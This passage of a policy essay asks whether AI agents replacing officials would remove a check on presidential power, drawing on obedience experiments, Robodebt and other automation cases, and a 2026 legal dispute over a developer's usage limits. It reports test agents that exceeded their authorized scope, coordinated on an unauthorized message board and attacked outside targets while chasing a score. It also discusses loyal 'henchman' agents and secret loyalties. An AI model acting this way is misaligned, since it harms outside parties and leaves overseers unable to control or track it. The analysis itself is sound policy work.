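The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Full cheating on the die rolls earned the writer about 25 cents more than honesty, and an agent who refused lost a small bonus. The risk of losing a career would make officials refuse less often, but they would refuse more often if the order could ruin somebody's life.

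The participants were also members of the public, who had sworn no oath, had no agency lawyer to consult and faced no prosecution for obeying. Oaths, lawyers and the risk of prosecution give officials reasons to refuse, as the resignations over the Watergate tapes and the Adams case showed. But officials also have routines and colleagues that make obedience feel normal.

Nobody in Köbis and colleagues' experiment had a boss, and human compliance with a superior could be well above the 42 percent they found among strangers. In an experiment published in 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that people would give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an authority figure told them to. Rank affects models too. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models act out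 conversations between pairs such as a police captain and a lieutenant. Compliance with unsafe requests was 2 to 4 percentage points higher when the request came from the senior role. With GPT-5, it was 7.4 percent instead of 5.2. If rank affects people much more than that, the gap between officials and AI agents would be smaller than the die-roll results suggest.

Finally, the wrongdoing was obvious, since reporting a two as a six is a lie. A president's order usually comes with a legal argument, and a person who doubts the argument cannot be sure of being right. People may refuse much less often in such cases, and models may treat a legal memo as permission, much as the purchasing agents treated a manager's note.

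The 25 to 40 percent compliance figure is a weak guide to how officials would behave. The results for models are more useful because an agency would install models much like the ones researchers test. Those results show that obedience varies widely with the model, the subject and the wording, which weakens the idea that an AI workforce would obey every order by default.

### A direct comparison

A more informative experiment would give serving or recently retired officials and AI agents the same work. For example, each would handle an inbox of invented cases from a benefits office, with the same files, legal manual and power to approve or stop a payment. Among dozens of ordinary tasks, the researchers would plant some orders that were lawful but unwise, some of disputed legality and some that were plainly illegal. They would vary whether the order came from a supervisor or directly from the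 White House, whether it specified a method or only a target, and whether it came with a legal memo justifying it.

The researchers would need to record not only refusals but also delays, partial compliance, written objections and reports to an inspector general. The person playing the president should be able to respond by rewording the order, offering something in return or threatening dismissal. Independent lawyers could then compare the first order with what finally happened. That difference measures bargaining power much better than a refusal rate does. Lawful orders would show how often officials and AI agents block instructions they should follow.

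The researchers would need to test several versions of the AI agents, including one with the developer's default settings, one told to put the president first and one told to put the law first. Some trials should mix AI agents with people, for example by putting agents in 15 of 20 posts, to see whether the remaining human officials still notice a bad order and can stop it. Reliably detecting a difference between 40 and 60 percent compliance would take about 100 officials in each group, so only a few of these variations could include people.

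No experiment could ethically put an official's real career at risk, so the human results would still understate the pressure to obey. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so Okamoto and colleagues set their test in an ordinary workplace chat. The cases would also have to be new, because a model's training data could include the Adams prosecution and its outcome.

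## What happened where governments have already automated officials' work

Governments have been moving decisions from officials to computers since the 1960s. Most early systems applied fixed rules and were much simpler than AI agents, but they show what happens to bargaining power when caseworkers no longer make the decisions.

### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how automation changed two parts of Dutch government. Until the 1960s, the officials who awarded student grants judged each case themselves and often knew the students. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education.

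In the mid-1960s the department installed computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice they pressed a button to accept. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at a case only if the student objected.

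Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, a term they take from Lipsky. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that proposes or makes the decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer complaints.

Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way. Before 1990, a driver might face a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge, any of whom could be lenient. After that, a camera photographed the license plate and a central agency's computer sent a fixed fine. Prosecutors could once reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this. The agency wanted so little contact with drivers that it at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

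Discretion moved to the people who turned the law into software, because they had to define its vague terms and choose which records to link. An administrative court later rejected how the designers of the student system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis thought this power should be controlled mainly by political means, since designers in effect write rules instead of applying them.

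They also saw gains. An official's personal bias could no longer affect a grant, and they cited research in which expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions. In their account, the legislature benefited more than any minister, since detailed statutes came with both changes. They expected the pattern in large, centralized agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would reach teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extended the description to organizations that use data science to plan their interventions. An order to close half the farm offices would be harder to automate this way because it sets a goal and gives no if-then rule.

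Other scholars think computers can strengthen frontline officials. Stephen Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, review both positions and argue that AI redistributes discretion among levels of government. One example is SALER, which the Spanish region of Valencia uses to flag possible irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and can dismiss them. Goldsmith and Yang also cite Dutch research on subsidies, in which monitoring software recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used. A minister reading those records could think the social workers had far less freedom than they did.

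### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when ministers want quick results and the law stands in the way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report.

The idea came from staff at the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits. The department already compared the yearly pay that employers reported to the tax office with the income that recipients declared every fortnight. When the figures did not match, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment.

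Robodebt was meant to remove the officer. The computer compared the records, and the department told recipients to go online and explain any difference. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly figure, the software generally spread their pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income in the second half. Averaging would assign her A$500 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, so the system would calculate that she had received too much benefit. Recipients then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

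Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". On February 20, 2015, he agreed that officials should develop the Robodebt proposal, and Cabinet adopted it in that year's budget. The proposal covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have needed about 43 years to check them all. Ministers expected the wider package, most of which was Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

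Officials knew about the problem before any letters went out. According to a government summary of the Commission's report, a departmental analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts officers had calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not fit the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. One of the department's officials strongly advised against the plan.

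The paper Morrison signed mentioned that the law would have to change. Within two weeks, although the scheme had not changed, the draft budget proposal said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way officials assessed income would stay the same.

Compliance officers also objected. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that from early 2016 one of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk with concerns about the debts that averaging would raise. Under the old process, an officer who had such doubts could have asked the employer for the real figures and dropped the case. Now she could only complain, and the full rollout went ahead that September.

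After a last trial stage with about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. To push people online, it deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, as the Dutch traffic agency had once done. By late January 2017, it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the new system. The press carried many reports of people with plainly wrong debts, and one report concerned a young man's suicide.

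The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers defended it for almost three more years, and several checks failed. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, relied on misleading explanations from officials and declared the debts accurate. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department corrected those cases and continued the scheme. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version.

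Lawsuits by two recipients ended the scheme. The government cancelled the first recipient's debt just before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide, according to the University of Sydney (2023). It cancelled the second debt too, but that case continued because the government would not pay interest on money it had already collected. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. That November, four and a half years after the first pilot, ministers stopped using the data as the only evidence of a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

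### Command, or losing sight

Robodebt let ministers act on hundreds of thousands of cases without having to hire, persuade or overrule the compliance officers who used to check them. In that sense it gave them command over the front line. But they did not get the savings they expected. Officials had overestimated both the number and the size of the debts. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions, which restored some of the human labor the scheme was supposed to remove.

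Official inquiries have disagreed about how much ministers knew. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026) then investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to SBS, one was a senior official who intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the 2015 budget proposal. The other, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She had herself raised concerns about averaging two years earlier.

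The investigators cleared Morrison and three others. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that they attributed his failure to realize the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that this cleared him of the allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

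Even on the reading most favorable to him, ministers did not know what was happening in the scheme in 2015 because people, not software, hid things from them. The Royal Commission was struck by how far officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Those officials had a career reason to please ministers. Having a stake of their own can therefore make subordinates less candid as well as less obedient. Ministers have a weaker excuse after January 2017, when newspapers were reporting what was going wrong.

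The software did increase the damage a misleading document could do. Under the old process, thousands of checks would have shown that the estimates were wrong before most of the debts went out. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described the system as business rules that could not move outside defined actions. A modern AI agent might notice from the file that a woman had worked for only half the year, but it might also follow an instruction to treat the tax figure as conclusive. The experiments on purchasing agents and dishonest tax returns give little reason to count on it to refuse.

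### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by automatically accusing people of fraud. It began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and in about two years wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, who faced penalties of up to four times the money they had supposedly taken. A state review found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. The agency stopped making findings this way in 2015, after lawsuits and protests, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

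In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay their childcare support, often in full because of small paperwork errors. Software scored applications for risk and counted foreign nationality against applicants. Officials still examined the applications with high scores but did not know why the software had picked them. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on her memo. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

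Much of the harshness there came from the law and from the courts, which for years upheld full repayment, so better software would not have solved it. In both the Dutch and Australian cases, a government lawyer had identified the problem years before ministers dealt with it. Neither lawyer's advice gave her bargaining power, because the payments and debt notices did not need her consent.

### The US executive branch

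American agencies use AI widely, but mostly to assist officials. The federal inventory lists 3,611 uses, but it counts a chatbot that a few lawyers try out the same as a system that screens millions of claims. It therefore cannot show what share of the government's work AI agents do without a person signing off, and no agency publishes that figure. The inventory also leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department's individual uses.

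Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a military system that analyzes video, can do what once took 2,000. Rozenshtein also cites FBI algorithms that assess thousands of tip-line calls a day for threat and credibility, and systems at the federal cybersecurity agency that block more than a billion suspicious network connection requests across the government in a year. Only the cybersecurity systems act on their own, and people could never have done that job by hand. Maven comes closest to replacing officials, but the officials it replaces watched video and did not decide whether to attack.

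AI agents that carry out several steps are newer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $800 million in total, partly to develop such agents. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff the option of using agents for tasks such as managing meetings and reviewing product applications. An April 2025 White House memo requires agencies to provide human oversight for high-impact AI, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement.

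In the best-known attempt to use AI on the bureaucracy itself, officials could refuse to cooperate. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, federal employees received an email asking them to list by Monday night about five things they had done the previous week. Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting effort, wrote online that failing to reply would count as resigning. NBC News reported that a language model would read the replies to help judge whether each person's work was necessary.

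The heads of several agencies, including the FBI and the State and Defense Departments, told their staff not to reply for the time being. Trump had appointed those agency heads a few weeks earlier. By Monday the personnel office had told agencies that replying was voluntary. Musk later called the exercise a "pulse check", and the office formally ended it that August.

Software could have read two million replies in an afternoon, but getting them required the cooperation of cabinet secretaries, who did not want outsiders managing their staff or, in some agencies, collecting details of sensitive work. This is very close to what Neustadt described. A White House that searched employees' messages directly, as Rozenshtein expects, would not need anyone to reply, but it would still need access to each department's systems.

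### Whether human reviewers overrule the machine

Agencies usually respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will check the result. This protects people only to the extent that the reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree.

Some reviewers have no authority to correct automated decisions. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Vietnamese for "Concerns about risks when AI takes part in administrative decisions") covers a warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity. The Australian government uses a tool to set the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its mistakes. In September 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and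 allow a review. The House of Representatives has not yet voted on it.

Reviewers with authority can help, but not reliably. In Michigan, the same state review found that 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong when a person had taken some part in them. That is still a failure, but it was less than half the error rate of the computer alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

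The results were more encouraging in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores calls to a child abuse hotline for risk. For a time, a fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. The workers also used other information about the family.

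The example closest to a president's contested order comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When ICE arrests someone, software recommends whether to hold the person, and an officer can overrule it. In 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, the agency changed the software so that it no longer recommended release. According to a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of the people it rated as low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3 percent over the next two years.

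Under Obama, ICE officers had resisted years of memos telling them to be more lenient. Under Trump, results changed almost completely when the software changed. The officers may have accepted the software's recommendation by habit, but many of them probably agreed with it, and their supervisors wanted more detention too. The case therefore cannot show what the software would have achieved against officers who disagreed, but it does show that officers may hardly use their right to overrule software when they and their supervisors agree with it.

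The evidence suggests that reviewers catch errors when they have information the software lacks and can act on it. They tend to approve when they see only the score, or when they must justify every disagreement but can agree with one click.

### What nobody has yet observed

The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to run much of its government on AI agents. Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, set aside 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027 and aims to automate all government processes. Even if the government meets these targets, the results could be weak evidence for or against Neustadt's argument, because the country's rulers do not face an independent legislature or a civil service protected from them.

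In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said the system would take over decisions on public contracts. The prime minister remained responsible for it. A system that awards contracts could reduce officials' opportunities for bribery, but nobody would expect it to receive an order to prosecute a rival or fire on a crowd.

As of October 2026, no government is publicly known to have replaced with software the officials who receive a leader's contested orders, such as prosecutors, military commanders and agencies' chief lawyers. The automated systems described here took over mostly routine decisions. Robodebt and the ICE software came closest, because a disputed policy reached people through software, but in both cases officials had designed or approved the change and could have refused.

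The change may also be hard to see. Asylum decisions are a likely place for it to start, since they are numerous, politically contested and mostly paperwork. An agency could keep its asylum officers, give them a model's recommendation and measure how quickly they sign. Officially, a person would still decide every case. To detect the change, an outsider would need to know how often officers disagreed with the model and whether those who did faced consequences.

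## Whom AI agents obey and how reliably

An outsider trying to predict what an asylum model would do with a contested order would need to know how reliably it follows instructions and whose instructions it ranks highest when the president, the law and the company that built it conflict. Better engineering can make the model follow instructions more reliably, but someone has to decide whose instructions come first.

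### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills went astray and broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

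METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked rather than steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6 percent, though part of the increase may reflect skill, since a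 weaker model can try the same thing and fail. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Most of these were tests of hacking ability, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent closing farm offices would do something it shouldn't. But the agents came from the companies a government would be most likely to buy from, and the people in charge did not always know what the agents were doing.

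Agents like these do not give a president command. If 1,200 of them ran a benefits agency and 700 began pursuing a goal nobody had set, the president might learn of it from the newspapers. He would have nothing to bargain with and could only switch them off until somebody found the fault. OpenAI did this repeatedly in 2026, pausing some training and later much of the use of its most capable models. An agency that pays pensions cannot tolerate a few weeks of such pauses the way a company can.

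Unreliable agents are also a poor check on a president's illegal orders. Suppose 10 of a president's 100 orders are illegal. Human officials obstruct 10 orders, 6 of them illegal, because the law and their consciences guide them to some extent. An AI agent also fails to carry out 10 orders, but for reasons unrelated to the law, so on average it stops 1 illegal order and 9 legal ones. The president faces the same amount of obstruction in both cases, but the agent stops only a sixth as many illegal orders.

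An agent's departures from its instructions may even favor the president. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently pursuing a score. An agent given a target for disability cuts might similarly break the law to reach it.

Unreliable AI agents protect the public in one indirect way, because a president who cannot trust them has to keep human officials. That protection lasts only until the agents become reliable.

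### Whose instructions come first

Developers train models to give some instructions more weight than others. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the company's own fixed rules first, then the instructions of the business or agency that deploys the model, then those of the individual user. Text that the model merely reads, such as an email or a web page, has no authority of its own. Anthropic uses a similar order for its model, Claude.

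This ranking does not include the president. If a clerk pasted a presidential directive into a conversation, the model would by default treat it as a document the clerk had supplied. The model would treat it as a command only if the agency's standing instructions required that, and whoever wrote those instructions could give the same rank to the secretary, the agency's general counsel or a statute.

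An AI workforce could put the leader, the law, or the developer's rules first. It could also appear to do one of these while secretly serving someone else.

| What the agents rank first | A lawful order | An illegal order | Whom the president still has to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | They carry it out | They carry it out | The people who install and maintain the system |
| The law | They carry it out | They refuse | Whoever decides what the law means, or a person willing to act instead |
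| The developer's rules | They carry it out unless the rules forbid it | They refuse if the rules cover it | The developer, or a competing supplier |
| Someone else, in secret | They carry it out when it suits that person | They carry it out when it suits that person | Someone he may not know exists |

Agents that put the leader first come closest to turning persuasion into command. Forethought worries about this singular loyalty. Agents that put the law first would leave a president's lawful powers intact and might increase them, since nobody would stall on a lawful order. Secret loyalties also endanger the president, who might believe he commanded a department that answered to a company executive, a foreign intelligence service or an aide to his predecessor.

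Following the developer's rules is the case closest to present practice, and the two leading companies have written rules about power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands", and that replacing those people with AI "might remove an important check". Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures even if Anthropic itself asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or concealed. Anthropic adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

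OpenAI's Model Spec begins from the principle that "humanity should be in control" of how people use and shape AI. In it, OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

These rules address the problem in Neustadt's terms, by giving the machine some of the reluctance that officials have. But a published rule is only an aim, and in the PowerBench experiment, models from many developers still helped with about six in ten requests to take power from a whole society. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for its models for the general public and notes that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so a version built for a defense ministry could behave differently.

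### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In early 2026, a developer's rules conflicted with a president's wishes. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic let the department do things it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret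 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the written limits and could not directly see how the department used the model. It would probably have learned of a broken promise only if someone inside had talked.

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. The instruction applies only to the Defense Department, but the department is one of the government's largest buyers.

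Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a use could be lawful only because Congress had never considered it. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough when a mistake could kill people. The surveillance argument is a political judgment about what the law ought to forbid, while the weapons argument is about reliability, which a supplier knows more about than its customer does.

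The two sides exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

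Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth also announced that defense contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

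Trump's order was close to self-executing. It was public and clear, it came from him, and agencies could comply by ceasing to do something. The court described agencies following it, although some took only interim steps or none. But the order could not give the department what it had wanted, Claude without conditions. Just after banning Anthropic, the department was still negotiating with it and wrote that "we are very close here". By August it was discussing the use of the company's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Neustadt would have recognized this situation, in which the president's command succeeded but he still had to bargain.

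### What the courts decided

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the underlying question as whether the department or a private company should decide what an AI tool can safely do. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while the case continued. Its judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

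On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of the three actions it was defending. The government had suggested that Anthropic could tamper with Claude inside a national security system, then conceded that the company had no such access. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a hearing. She stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier but could not destroy a company for disagreeing.

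On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the difference from the California case to the wording of the laws. The statute in California concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applied in Washington, covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority didn't need to find bad intent. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for speaking out.

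The majority also relied on Anthropic's training of Claude to decline some tasks, which is more relevant to obedience than the contract. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear a refusal at a bad moment. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two pieces of evidence for this: Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. The refusals seem to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic fixed the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied. According to the ruling, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), what mattered was "what Anthropic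 does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the second statute as requiring malicious intent too, and nobody had shown any.

The California injunction and the exclusion from defense contracts under the other law both remain in force, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to hear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

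### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The case against a supplier's veto is that nobody elected the supplier. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. AFPI accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a company cannot build its product into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection applies under any president, because a supplier with other views could use the same power to stop a president from enforcing civil rights law or defending an ally.

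On the other side, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties wrote to the D.C. Circuit in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get it excluded. They also thought the designation had come before the reasons for it.

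Whether Anthropic's refusal counts as a veto depends on what "veto" means. Before the department signed, Anthropic said it would not sell on certain terms. That stopped the department from using Anthropic's product for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but not from using another company's model for them. Any seller can refuse terms, and the buyer can plan around the refusal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

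A refusal that appears during an operation is more troubling, because if a model stops responding under a rule the unit never saw, a private company has made a military decision without being there. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the government's response excessive but accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about a supplier's reliability. A fair rule would require suppliers to disclose in advance what their models will refuse, and agencies to test the models before relying on them.

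Even when such a veto is legitimate, it is a weak check on a president. To the extent that this one worked, it did so because one company's founders held particular views and were willing to lose money over them. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Hegseth pointed out that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Schneier and Sanders doubt that AI companies will stand up to a president. Anthropic did, but its punishment gives the next company a reason not to.

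The veto also covers only what the company cares about. An order to audit the president's critics would not have crossed either of Anthropic's red lines in the contract, although Claude's training might have led it to refuse.

### Agents that follow the law, and henchmen

Law-following AI would take its limits from public law instead of a company's values. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in the *Fordham Law Review*, sets out the idea, mainly for high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. That matters for the disability target, since the president's instruction to cut spending might be lawful but the quickest method might not be.

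The opposite is the AI henchman, which is loyal without legal limits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine a Seal Team Six of AI henchmen ordered to kill the president's rival, as in Sotomayor's example. If developers had trained the henchmen to treat disloyalty as the worst failure, no threat of legal penalty would deter them, and they might carry out an order that one hopes any human soldier would refuse.

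Law-following AI also needs a change in the law, because legal duties apply to persons and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose making agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly and search for new ones, whereas earlier scholars assumed that somebody would have to translate each statute into computer code.

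O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should follow the law rather than good values because an elected legislature makes the law, everyone can find the text, and courts exist to settle what it means. Companies that train models on their own ideas of right and wrong have neither a legislature's authority nor a way of settling disputes.

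The Defense Department's contract term resembles law-following AI. Read literally, a term that makes an agent available for all lawful uses would exclude unlawful ones. The agent would also conduct the lawful mass surveillance that Anthropic objected to, because it would have no ground for refusing. But the term leaves the department to decide what is lawful, while a law-following agent would have to form some view of its own, and most objections to law-following AI concern that view.

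#### Uncertain law

Many of the orders that matter most are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. In 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills. Roosevelt and Truman had appointed all nine Supreme Court justices, so a system that predicted rulings might well have forecast a win for Truman, but the Court ruled against him six to three.

One proposal from the workshop is that an agent should act on a prediction of what courts would do. Someone then has to choose how much risk of illegality the agent should accept. Suppose an administration gives 100 doubtful orders, each with a 30 percent chance of being unlawful. An agent that refuses whenever the risk exceeds 20 percent will stop all 100, including about 70 lawful ones, while an agent that refuses only above 50 percent will carry out all 100, including about 30 unlawful ones. Human officials face the same uncertainty,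 but they can ask a colleague, act on part of the order, or do the reversible steps first. Designers could build AI agents to do the same, and many of the best responses to an uncertain order are of this kind.

The workshop's participants raised further difficulties. An agent's designers must decide whether it reads statutes literally or by their purpose, and that one decision would apply across the government. People also don't want every law enforced perfectly, even laws they approve of, such as speed limits. For this reason O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should obey every law with complete rigor, and the proposal would begin with a core of constitutional and criminal law. Testing is also hard. Models have improved quickly at law exams, but exam questions can leak into a model's training material, and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of the opinions that models learn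 from.

#### Lawyers who say yes

A president rarely orders something that his own lawyers call illegal. Human officials, too, have acted on those lawyers' advice. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that interrogators could waterboard a prisoner without committing torture. Goldsmith, who later led that office, withdrew its main memo on the subject in 2004. In 2009 the attorney general said he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on such advice in good faith.

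The lawyers' authority grew in February 2025, when an executive order made the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on every employee of the executive branch. An AI agent trained to accept those interpretations would follow the law as the president's appointees describe it. One opinion approving an illegal order would then lead every agent to treat the order as legal on the same day, while human officials would differ in how readily they believed it. Purchasing agents ignored an environmental rule once a manager gave permission, which suggests that a confident memo might be enough to make agents carry out such an order.

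Alternatively, an agent could give the office's opinion some weight but make its own prediction of what a court would hold. This would be a much stronger check, but it would also make the agent's designers and the company that trained it a rival source of legal advice inside the executive branch, which brings back the objection to a private veto.

#### Hidden loyalties

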